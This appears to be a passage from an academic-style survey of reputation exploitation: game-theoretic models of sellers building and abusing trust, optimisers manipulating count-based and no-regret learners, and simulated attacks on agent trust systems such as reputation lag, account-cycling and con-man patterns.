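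Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a patient seller. The buyers see how many times the seller behaved well or badly in the last *K* rounds, but not in what order, and they don't know how long the game has lasted. Pei proves that the seller never gains by exploiting a clean record and restoring it later. The seller can also secure at least the payoff from always behaving well, even if buyers see only one past round.

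Two assumptions explain the difference. Liu and Skrzypacz let buyers see the exact order of recent actions, and they assume that good behaviour costs the seller more when buyers trust it. Pei hides the order and assumes that good behaviour costs less under trust. He gives the example of a firm whose high-end product breaks down less often than its basic one, so good customer service costs less to provide to buyers of the high-end version. Under this assumption, a seller who repeatedly builds trust and then exploits it behaves well when doing so costs more and badly when good behaviour would cost less. Hiding the order matters because buyers must then treat all records with the same count of each action alike.

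Pei also finds that a longer memory can leave buyers worse off. Suppose buyers trust the seller only if they think it will behave well with probability at least 3/4. If they see three past rounds or fewer, a patient seller behaves well almost all the time in every equilibrium. If they see ten, there is an equilibrium in which it betrays them twice in every ten rounds. A buyer who sees two betrayals in the last ten rounds knows that the seller is strategic but not when it will next betray. She puts the chance of betrayal in her round at 2/10, which is below her limit of 1/4, so she trusts the seller. With longer memories, more buyers can see each betrayal, but each buyer has less reason to punish it. This may matter in practice because, as Pei notes, eBay shows the number of positive and negative ratings from the last six months but not their exact timing.

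Letting buyers see one another's choices can do more harm to a seller's reputation than shortening the buyers' memory. In the model in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2022), each buyer sees the seller's last few actions and at least the previous buyer's decision. If the prior probability that the seller is the commitment type is small enough, then in some equilibria even a very patient seller earns no more than it would without any reputation.

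In the simplest case, the first buyer declines to trust, and each later buyer nearly always copies the one before. The seller loses something in each round that it behaves well without being trusted, and its good behaviour changes what buyers do only slowly. If that loss equals the payoff from an honest deal with a trusting buyer, the next buyer has only about a 1% chance of trusting when the discount factor is 0.99, and about 0.1% when it is 0.999. A more patient seller therefore has to wait longer, and the losses during the wait cancel everything it would gain.

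Buyers are cautious because they fear that a seller with a clean record will exploit it and then rebuild it. Pei shows that the failure depends on buyers seeing other buyers' choices. It disappears if buyers see only the seller's previous action and the seller gives up less by behaving well when buyers trust it. It also disappears if buyers sometimes receive private evidence of good behaviour strong enough to outweigh the previous buyer's choice.

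### When the player may be somebody new

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs some way to renew doubt about a player's type. For example, a business might change hands without customers noticing. Suppose this happens with probability 0.01 in each round, and one new owner in ten is committed to high effort. Even if customers are certain in one round that the owner is strategic, in the next they will assign a probability of 0.001 to the owner being committed, which is small but gives the business a basis for rebuilding its reputation.

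Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, derive a minimum payoff for a player who may be replaced without opponents noticing. This minimum holds after any history, not only at the start. It approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient and replacement becomes rarer, provided that the two change at suitable rates and opponents consider enough types possible. Even a player that has already betrayed people can therefore hope to win trust again, because an honest successor might have taken its place.

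Observers may instead choose when to replace the player. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who see an incumbent politician's noisy record and decide whether to keep the incumbent or draw a newcomer. Good politicians always work, while opportunists would rather shirk but want to stay in office.

When effort is only a small burden, records are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But there are others in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. In these, voters sometimes remove an incumbent whose record is better than average, because they correctly expect an opportunist at that stage to shirk more than a new one would. When incentives are too weak to make opportunists work all the time, voters put up with more shirking early on, but every equilibrium eventually leaves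 a good politician in office permanently. Kartik and colleagues attribute this to selection. Every opportunist's record eventually becomes bad enough for voters to prefer a newcomer, even one who will probably shirk, while each good politician has some chance of earning a reputation that lasts.

### When an honest player fears a bad name

Concern for reputation can also destroy trust that would have been justified. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki imagine a mechanic who alone can tell whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up, which are equally likely. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repair the mechanic did, but not which the car needed.

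Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth −2. An honest mechanic always chooses the right repair, which is an engine replacement half the time, while a bad mechanic replaces every engine. An honest mechanic is therefore worth 1 to the customer and a bad one −0.5 on average, so customers will hire a mechanic only if the posterior probability that the mechanic is bad is at most 2/3. Each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad.

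If the posterior is already above 1/2, one more engine replacement will push it past 2/3 and end the mechanic's business, whereas a tune-up would prove that the mechanic is good. A patient good mechanic therefore tunes up every car, even those that need a new engine. Customers foresee this, expect −0.5 from the good mechanic as well, and stay away. This lowers the cutoff from 2/3 to 1/2, and the same reasoning then lowers it to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9, and so on.

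Ely and Välimäki prove that the most a good mechanic can earn in any equilibrium falls to zero as the mechanic becomes more patient, however small the initial doubt about the mechanic. Returning customers can prevent this loss because they have a reason to risk hiring a mechanic now to learn something useful for later.

Part of the trouble is that the record lists repairs without the reasons for them. If half of all engines need replacing, a mechanic who replaces half of them at random will have the same record as an honest one. Luo and Wolitzky (2024) study the general problem in *Marginal Reputation*. A player who acts on private information can build a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for taking it at the right times. They show that the player can still secure its Stackelberg payoff in some games. Roughly, this requires that the player not prefer any other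 way of matching the same mix of actions to its private information.

Customers may also be unsure how to interpret the signals. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) gives examples in which a player then earns much less than its commitment payoff, even though opponents think it may be committed. Vong describes the model as one where the same signal can be good news about the player in one state of the world and bad news in another.

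The main conditions push exploitation in these directions:

| Condition | Effect on exploitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Increases it near the end | Good behaviour has less and less future trust to protect |
| More patience | Delays it, but can raise the total gain | The player can afford to spend longer earning trust |
| Noisy signals of behaviour | Increase it at first, then wear it out | One betrayal costs little, but many leave a recognisable pattern |
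| Full and exact record | Can prevent it for as long as the player values future trust | One betrayal exposes a player who imitates a type that never betrays |
| Short record that includes the order of actions, with good behaviour dearer under trust | Makes it recur | Old betrayals drop out of view |
| Counts from a few recent rounds, with good behaviour cheaper under trust | Nearly eliminate it if the player is patient | Buyers have reason to punish even one visible betrayal |
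| Counts from many recent rounds, with the same costs | Allow regular betrayals | Buyers don't know when the next one is due |
| Unnoticed replacement of the player | Lets it resume after exposure | Observers can never rule out an honest successor |
| Replacement by the observers | Ends it eventually if incentives are weak, but may not if they are strong | Weak incentives lead voters to remove every opportunist in the end |

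## How much can a player gain against an opponent who counts its past actions?

Most of the buyers discussed so far reason about what a strategic seller would do. A count-based learner looks only at the totals of past actions, so it is easier to mislead, and the gain from misleading it can be calculated exactly.

The buyer with the plain beta score trusts a seller as long as the record holds at least as many honoured deals as betrayals. A seller can keep this buyer's trust forever by alternating between honouring and betraying. It has to honour first, because an opening betrayal would lower its score to 1/3 and it would never get another deal. The seller earns 1 from each honoured deal and 2 from each betrayal, so alternating earns an average of 1.5 per round, compared with 1 for always honouring.

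No other plan does noticeably better. An honoured deal gives both sides 1, and a betrayal gives the seller 2 and the buyer −1, so after *N* deals

seller's total = 1.5*N* − (buyer's total)/2.

The buyer stops trusting once its own total falls to −1, so the seller cannot get more than 1.5*N* + 0.5. When the number of rounds is odd, the seller reaches that maximum by adding one more betrayal at the end. Over three rounds, for example, it honours, betrays and betrays again, for a total of 5.

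The seller's Stackelberg payoff, which it gets by announcing a fair coin toss, is also 1.5 per round. The deception bonus for the whole game is therefore 0 if the number of rounds is even and 0.5 if it is odd, however long the game lasts.

Exploiting this buyer's trust therefore earns the seller 50% more than honesty would, but almost no more than the coin would. Nearly all of the gain comes from being unreliable, not from misleading the buyer. Alternating, unlike the coin, works without an announcement, but a buyer who looked at the order of past deals would soon be able to predict the next betrayal.

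### Games with a large bonus, and games with none

Ahmadi and colleagues study this kind of exploitation in two-player games in general. One player, the *optimiser*, knows how its opponent learns, and it plans its own actions for all *T* rounds. The opponent is a count-based learner, usually one that plays *follow-the-leader*, which means it chooses the action that would have earned the most in total against the optimiser's past actions. This rule is optimal if the optimiser's next action is drawn at random from its past ones. The buyer above also plays follow-the-leader, since always trusting would have earned the number of honoured deals minus the number of betrayals, and always declining 0.

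One of their games amounts to guessing heads or tails. The optimiser chooses a side of the coin, and the learner guesses heads, guesses tails or passes. The learner wins 1 from the optimiser if it guesses correctly and loses 1 if it guesses wrong. If it passes, it gets a tiny payment and the optimiser gets nothing.

The optimiser's Stackelberg payoff is 0. If it announces a fair coin, the learner passes. If it announces a clearly lopsided one, the learner guesses the likelier side and wins on average. Against follow-the-leader, however, the optimiser can simply alternate:

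| Round | Heads and tails shown so far | Learner's move | Optimiser shows | Optimiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | guesses heads (breaking a tie) | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | passes | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | passes | tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |

The last two rows repeat for as long as the game lasts, so the optimiser earns about 1/2 per round and the bonus is about *T*/2. This is so profitable because the optimiser loses nothing by planting the false expectation, since it shows the extra tails while the learner is passing. In the trust game, the seller gives up 1 each time it repairs its record, because it has to honour a deal it could have betrayed.

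If payoffs have no upper limit, neither does the bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues modify a similar game by adding a jackpot that the optimiser can collect once, after equalising the counts of its past actions. They also give a game in which the bonus is zero. One of the learner's actions always pays the learner 1, and the other always pays it 0. The optimiser would get 10 if the learner chose the worse action, but no record of past play will make it do so.

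An optimiser that simply makes its best reply to the learner's next move can do badly. In the trust game, the best reply to trust is betrayal, which earns 2 once and then ends trade. Another of their games has an action that always pays the optimiser 0 but makes the learner expect more of the same. If the optimiser never uses it, it earns 1 per round. If it uses it every other round, it can earn, say, 10 in each of the rounds between, for an average of 5. (The optimiser could get almost the same average by announcing a nearly even mix of the two actions, so this game rewards planning but hardly rewards deception.)

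The optimiser doesn't always have a short pattern of actions it can profitably repeat. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which the optimiser has five actions and only one outcome is profitable for it. The learner allows that outcome only when several tallies, built from the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, all cancel out. The optimiser can't reach the profitable outcome before round 12,901.

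### Working out the best sequence

Trying every sequence of actions is hopeless even in short games, but a count-based learner makes most of that work unnecessary. Two histories with the same counts produce the same reply, so the optimiser only needs to know the best total it could have earned on the way to each set of counts. Ahmadi and colleagues calculate these totals by *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a long problem from the answers to shorter ones. If *V* is the best total for a given set of counts, then

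Let *V*(counts) be the highest total payoff a player can earn by playing each action the number of times given in the counts. For each action that could have come last, the player's best total is *V*(earlier counts), where the earlier counts leave out that last action, plus the action's payoff against the learner's reply to the earlier counts. *V*(counts) is the largest of these totals.

In the trust game, the best total from one honoured deal and one betrayal is 3, which the seller gets by honouring first. The buyer still trusts after one of each, so a second betrayal adds 2, and the best total from one honoured deal and two betrayals is 5. The optimiser fills in the whole table this way, finds the largest total for *T* rounds, and works backwards from it to recover the sequence of moves.

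With two actions and 100 rounds, there are 5,151 possible sets of counts, compared with about 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions. But the number of sets grows roughly as the number of rounds, *T*, raised to the power of the number of actions, and with ten actions it would be about 47 trillion.

Some learners count only the last *m* rounds. The optimiser must then track the order of its own last *m* actions to know which one is about to drop out of the count. Finding the best plan exactly takes time that grows exponentially with *m*, so Ahmadi and colleagues also offer approximations for games in which the optimiser's payoffs are never negative. One of them divides the game into blocks of *m* rounds. Any plan earns at least half of its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks, so the optimiser can use every other block just to set up the learner's memory, profit in the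 blocks between, and still get at least half of the best possible total.

In a very long game against a learner with a short memory, the optimiser can find the repeating cycle of actions with the highest average payoff. If it follows that cycle, its total loss compared with the best plan stays below a fixed amount, however many rounds there are. The learner does not improve with experience, so the optimiser can keep exploiting it throughout the game.

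A short memory can still protect the learner in a particular game. A buyer who counts only the latest deal never trusts again after a betrayal. A buyer who counts the last three trusts only if the seller honoured at least two of them, which lowers the seller's best long-run average from 1.5 to about 1.33.

All this assumes that the optimiser knows the learner's rule. Suppose instead that it has only a list of candidate rules, each with memory *m*. If the rules are deterministic, it can play a history to which two candidates would reply differently and use the learner's reply to rule out at least one. If the replies are random, this is slow because one reply proves little. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore treat the problem like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each candidate, the optimiser prepares a sequence of 2*m* actions, half to set up the learner's memory and half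 to exploit it. It then tries the sequences and gradually favours those with the highest payoffs.

The method guarantees about half of the best total payoff possible against the opponent's true rule, minus a loss from learning that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. It needs an action that gives both players zero and so can erase the learner's memory. Many real dealings have no such action, since a seller can't easily erase its record.

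Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL*, consider an opponent whose fixed strategy depends on the last few rounds, where the player doesn't know how many. Their algorithm learns the opponent's memory length while learning to play well, and its total shortfall also grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. However, the shortfall grows exponentially with the memory length, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this.

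### How large is the bonus in a random game?

The games above are hand-made, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against follow-the-leader in games with random payoffs between −1 and 1. They varied the number of actions in 25-round games and the number of rounds in three-action games, averaging 500 games for each setting.

The average bonus was consistently low in general-sum games, where both players can gain, and much larger in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. More actions increased the bonus in zero-sum games but made little difference in general-sum ones. In both, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bonus per round stayed about the same.

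Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that deception adds little when some outcomes suit both players, and larger general-sum games are more likely to contain such outcomes. In zero-sum games, much of the large bonus probably arises because follow-the-leader is deterministic. An optimiser that can predict its opponent's next move exactly has an advantage even if it did nothing to influence that move. Trust games are general-sum, so the low average is more relevant to them, though a random payoff table is rarely a trust game.

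### Learners with little regret

Follow-the-leader is a poor rule against an opponent who plans. The usual measure of its performance is *regret*, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round against the same opponent moves. In the guessing game, the learner loses about 1/2 per round but would have lost nothing by always passing, so its regret is about *T*/2.

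Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an adversary can exploit every deterministic learning rule by predicting the learner's action in each round, then setting that action's payoff to 0 and every other action's payoff to 1. The learner earns nothing, although at least one action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

Randomising solves the problem. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A standard example is *multiplicative weights*, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives an upper limit of 2√(ln *k*/*T*) on its average regret over *T* rounds with *k* actions. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 0.02 per round.

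In the guessing game, this would remove almost the entire bonus. Apart from the tiny payments for passing, the optimiser wins what the learner loses, and a learner who could have passed throughout can't lose more than its regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how much of that regret an optimiser can collect in zero-sum games against a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. It constructs strategies that collect an amount of the same order as the regret limit. If the learner chooses its learning speed well, this amount grows with the square root of *T*, so the gain per round approaches zero as *T* grows.

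In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study games that are not zero-sum. Under mild conditions, the optimiser can always get close to its Stackelberg payoff by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, since the learner will learn to play its best reply. The optimiser can't do better than that in the long run if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has only two actions. An optimiser facing a no-regret buyer who chooses only between trusting and declining therefore can't beat its Stackelberg payoff in the long run.

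With three actions, the protection can fail. In this game from Deng and colleagues, with one small adjustable payoff set at 0.1, the optimiser's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom. But if it announced Bottom more than half the time, the learner would reply with Middle. If it announces Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, and the optimiser averages 0. Announcing Bottom less often gets it 0 or less, so its Stackelberg payoff is 0.

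Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Multiplicative weights and several other popular rules are *mean-based*, meaning that they almost never play an action whose past total is well behind the best one. For simplicity, take a learner that always plays the action with the highest past total. These are the totals each of its actions would have earned:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
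|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for the first 550 rounds and Right for the remaining 450. The optimiser gets nothing from Left and 2 in each round of Right, for a total of 900, or 0.9 per round. A learner that used multiplicative weights would switch more gradually, but over a long game the result would be much the same. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but the learner avoids it until the end because it did badly in the first half of the game.

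The learner earns 0 over the whole game, the same as its best single action would have earned, so it has zero regret despite being misled for 450 rounds.

An optimiser can exploit a buying algorithm in the same way without betraying a promise. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller faces a buyer whose private valuation changes from round to round. If the buyer bids with a mean-based rule, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's gain from trade, which is more than it could earn from the best fixed price.

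### Learning rules that allow no bonus

The learner in the last example would have noticed its mistake if it had looked only at the 450 rounds in which it played Right, because Middle would have earned 450 more in total over those rounds. *Swap regret* measures such mistakes. To calculate it, we group the rounds by the action the learner played, find the best single replacement for each group, and add up the gains. A *no-swap-regret* learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero.

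Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimiser can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff per round against a learner whose swap regret is close to zero. In the rounds where such a learner played Right, Right was nearly its best reply to the mix of actions the optimiser used. The optimiser could have announced that mix and got nearly the same result, so its average payoff in those rounds can't be much above its Stackelberg payoff. The same holds for the rounds of every other action, and so for the whole game.

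Hartline explains that the learner keeps a separate tally for each action it plays. When it switches to Right, it starts a fresh tally in which Middle has no bad history. Middle looks better almost at once, so the learner moves to it and the optimiser gets −2.

A patient seller faces the same limit on its gains against buyers who update their beliefs correctly. Unlike those buyers, a no-swap-regret learner is protected without needing a prior or a theory of what the optimiser wants. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), every no-regret rule that an optimiser can't manipulate must be a no-swap-regret rule.

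The optimiser may earn more than its Stackelberg payoff for a long time before that limit takes effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner slightly prefers an action that gives the optimiser nothing. If the learner gains only 0.01 more from that action, an average swap regret of 0.005 lets the optimiser earn 0.5 per round, although its Stackelberg payoff is 0. A learner is most exposed when its own payoff barely depends on a choice that matters a great deal to its opponent.

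Private information weakens the guarantee too. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) considers learners whose payoffs depend on something only they know, such as how much they value an item today. To keep the guarantee, these learners need a stricter version of swap regret.

An optimiser may be able to exploit several learners at once even if each has no swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of a marketplace that may try to manipulate its sellers' pricing algorithms. They design rules that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness. But these rules must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption about how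 hard equilibria are to compute.

A learner may not want complete protection from manipulation. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points to contract settings in which both players do better when the learner uses a rule that the optimiser can manipulate. For a learner that doesn't know what its opponent wants, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) proposes choosing the learning rule that does best on average over the opponents it might meet.

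### How hard is optimal deception to compute?

Dynamic programming becomes impractical when the optimiser has many actions, and a much faster general method probably doesn't exist. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence of actions against follow-the-leader is *NP-hard*, even in zero-sum games. A fast method would therefore also solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Getting within any constant factor of the best total is just as hard. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) had earlier ruled out only much closer approximations, and its result applied to general-sum games.

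The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a game. In the puzzle, each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a long list is satisfied. Each of the optimiser's ordinary actions sets one variable. The learner has one action that lets the optimiser collect a very large prize, but it prefers other actions if the optimiser has set a variable twice or left a condition unsatisfied. The optimiser can therefore win the prize only by solving the puzzle. The proof requires the prize to be large compared with the number of rounds, and Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether zero-sum games with small whole-number payoffs are equally hard.

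Finding the best strategy against no-regret learners in general-sum games is also computationally hard. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that against multiplicative weights, any fast method must sometimes fall short of the best possible payoff by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and shows that letting the optimiser randomise doesn't help.

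Zero-sum games against no-regret learners are easier. An optimiser that makes its best reply in every round provably earns a total that falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. The optimiser can therefore plan well in these games, where it has little to gain, but it can't find the best plan in some of the games where it could gain a lot.

The hardness results should give a learner little reassurance, because they concern specially built games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier. An exploiter also doesn't need the best plan to do damage. The plan above that earned 0.9 per round was to play Top for a while and then switch to Bottom.

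## Which behaviour patterns defeat the trust scores used by software agents?

In a large market, a buyer rarely meets the same seller often enough to judge it from experience alone, so trust systems for software agents let buyers share what they know. Sharing also gives dishonest sellers new ways to cheat, most of which need little planning. Kerr and Cohen (2009) complain in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that designers usually test these systems against sellers who cheat at random. They built sellers that cheat on purpose, using only ordinary honest and dishonest sales, and these sellers defeated all five systems they tried.

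### How the systems combine experience and reports

The beta reputation system adds up everyone's counts of good and bad deals. If a buyer has had two good deals with a seller, and other buyers report six good deals and two bad ones, the combined record is eight good and two bad, for a score of 9/12, or 0.75. Jøsang and Ismail also describe a version that gives less weight to reports from people with poor reputations.

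TRAVOS, a later system that also uses beta distributions, starts with the buyer's own experience. It uses other buyers' reports only if that experience is too limited for a confident estimate, and it discounts each report according to how accurate that buyer's earlier reports were. REGRET and FIRE rate every deal on a scale from −1 to 1 and average the ratings, with more weight on recent ones. Both also use third-party reports. REGRET adds information about social relations, and FIRE adds information about the agent's role.

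Sharing reports protects new buyers who don't yet know any honest sellers. But reports arrive late, often leave out how much a deal was worth, and are tied to an account name rather than a person. Each of these weaknesses makes a different attack possible.

### Cheating before the ratings arrive

Online buyers usually pay first and find out later whether the seller was honest. Suppose ratings arrive 14 days after a sale, and a newcomer sells one item a day to buyers who use the plain beta score. If ratings arrived at once, buyers would stop trading with the newcomer after its first betrayal, and its total payoff would be 2. With the delay, it can betray 14 buyers before the first bad rating appears, for a total payoff of 28. Kerr and Cohen call this weakness *reputation lag*.

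Delays also arise when news travels by word of mouth. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, simulate 400 users and a single attacker. Whenever two connected users talk, they share all they know about the attacker's good and bad deals. Users refuse to deal with the attacker once they know of at least five more bad deals than good ones. If news reached everybody instantly, an attacker that only cheated could betray users five times in total. A fast enough attacker can betray each of the 400 users five times before the warnings spread, for a total of 2,000 betrayals.

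The attacker's speed mattered most. Its total number of betrayals rose most steeply when it acted about as often as all the users together talked. The order of its deals also mattered. When the attacker scattered good deals at random among its betrayals, each good deal allowed only about one extra betrayal. It did far better by making 64 good deals first, waiting for news of them to spread, and then cheating. Every user then credited it with all 64 and would tolerate 69 betrayals, which raised the maximum total to 27,600. Fast attackers that waited long enough came close to that total.

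Sirur and Muller had already proved, under some basic assumptions, that this order is the best one. They assume that old good deals never lose weight, so a score with forgetting may offer some protection. Working out a complete plan is much harder than choosing the order. Even if the attacker knows in advance when every pair of users will talk, deciding whether it can get away with a given number of betrayals is NP-hard. This difficulty hardly protects users, because such a simple plan nearly reaches the maximum.

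More frequent communication between users can help the attacker at first by spreading news of its good deals, but once everyone knows about them, it can only hurt the attacker. Sirur and Muller suggest shortening the delay before news reaches users or limiting how quickly anyone can trade, although a limit would also hold back busy honest sellers. They acknowledge that their fastest attackers are unrealistic where messages travel quickly, but consider the attack feasible where news takes days or weeks.

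Kerr and Cohen's own system, Basic Trunits, deals with the delay differently. A seller needs a number of trust units for each sale, based on the sale's value, and the market operator holds them until the buyer reports back. The seller earns extra units if the sale was honest and loses the held units if it was a fraud. The same units can't back two sales at once, so a seller with enough units for one sale can't use them to cheat 14 buyers. However, an honest seller can't accept more orders than its units cover. A seller with steady trade also accumulates units it doesn't need, and it can use those to cheat without affecting its normal business.

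### Honest on small sales, dishonest on large ones

If a seller makes ten honest sales at $10 each and then takes $1,000 for something it never ships, its beta score is 11/13, or about 0.85. In Kerr and Cohen's market, an honest seller keeps a quarter of the price as profit and a fraudulent one keeps all of it, so the ten honest sales earn $25 and the fraud earns $1,000. Ten more small, honest sales would raise the score to 21/23, or about 0.91, before the next fraud.

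As a remedy, Jøsang and Ismail offer the option of giving more weight to feedback on expensive deals. If every $10 counts as one act, the $1,000 fraud counts as 100 bad acts and lowers the score to 11/112, or about 0.10. This punishes the first fraud but doesn't prevent it, because the score before the fraud is 11/12 with or without the weighting. It also penalises honest sellers, since losing a single $1,000 parcel in the post lowers a seller's score to the same 0.10. Basic Trunits can block the first fraud, because a few small sales don't earn enough units to back a large one. But an honest newcomer then has to make many small sales before it can offer anything expensive.

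### Leaving, and coming back under a new name

A seller that is about to leave the market can safely cheat its last buyer and, if ratings arrive slowly, everyone who orders in its last two weeks. Kerr and Cohen consider this problem extremely difficult and find it in most systems, including their own.

A deposit that the seller loses if it cheats would help, but somebody has to judge whether it cheated. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention another possibility, from a model by the economist Steven Tadelis. If sellers can privately sell their names when they leave, they have a reason to keep a good record until then. But the new owner benefits from a record it didn't earn.

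A seller may also leave and return under a new name. A buyer who uses the plain beta score trusts newcomers, so the seller can betray the buyer, abandon the account and open another without ever having to build trust. If new accounts are free, the seller earns 2 and the buyer loses 1 in every round. With only one name, the seller could average no more than about 1.5 per round.

If buyers refused to deal with newcomers, no honest seller could get started. Friedman and Resnick look for a compromise in a prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Players meet at random, see the full record of each other's current names, and can change names freely. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, even though those players often betray them. Once a newcomer has a good record, established players cooperate with it. Anyone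 who betrays an established player and then changes names has to start again as a newcomer.

If a tenth of the players leave in each round and newcomers replace them, established players need to betray newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round is then about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Everyone could instead trust newcomers until the first betrayal and then stop cooperating altogether, but a single mistake would end all cooperation.

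An explicit entry fee can remove the gain from cheating and returning under a new name. In the buyer-seller game, a fee of 1 for each new name would cut the returning seller's payoff from 2 to 1 per round, no more than it could earn by staying honest under one name. But the fee would also take the entire payoff of an honest seller who wanted to make only one sale. When people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest traders.

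Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies the pseudonym, while encryption prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This removes the need for newcomer dues or fees, but newcomers must prove their identity to the intermediary. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar approach for online communities, where users can harass others and then easily abandon a damaged reputation.

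### The attacks in a simulated market

Kerr and Cohen tested most of these attacks in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack under test. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. In systems that used buyers' reports, buyers shared this information truthfully with everyone. Each simulation lasted 1,000 days, and the results cover the last 500.

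The test covered the beta system, TRAVOS, Basic Trunits and two others. Tran and Cohen's system uses only the buyer's own experience, while Yu and Singh's has buyers with too little experience ask their neighbours. The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a value above 100 means that cheating is more profitable than honesty.

| Sellers' behaviour | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
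|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, start a new account | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Always cheat, keep opening new accounts | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| All three of these attacks at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

A fraudulent sale earns four times the profit of an honest one at the same price, so a seller that always cheats needs just over a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn more. The beta system and TRAVOS withstood the 60-day attack because buyers had already found honest sellers by the time the cheats returned. Sellers that always cheated overcame this defence by advertising every product, including ones they couldn't supply. If one honest offer competes with nine fraudulent ones that have the same score, the buyer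 has a one in ten chance of choosing the honest seller.

Even sellers who delivered everything they sold profited from flooding the market with accounts, earning three to five times as much as honest sellers with one account. This isn't trust exploitation, because they never cheated anyone.

TRAVOS did slightly better than the beta system against random cheats but worse against every deliberate attack. Kerr and Cohen attribute this partly to TRAVOS's defence against false reports, which made buyers slow to accept true ones. Every buyer in the simulation reported honestly, so there were no false reports for the defence to block. Buyers with enough experience of a seller also missed other buyers' warnings when that seller began to cheat.

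The attackers didn't need to know which system they faced, because they ran the attacks side by side through separate accounts and lost nothing when one failed. Kerr and Cohen chose the timings arbitrarily and didn't tune them, so better attacks probably exist. But their market was unusually favourable to cheats, with free accounts, no limit on how much a seller could offer, and two dishonest sellers for every honest one.

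### Cycles of good behaviour and betrayal

A seller can also keep the same name and alternate between earning trust and abusing it. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) models a con man who behaves well a fixed number of times, betrays once, and repeats the pattern. In their example, an eBay seller ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and still has a rating above 90%.

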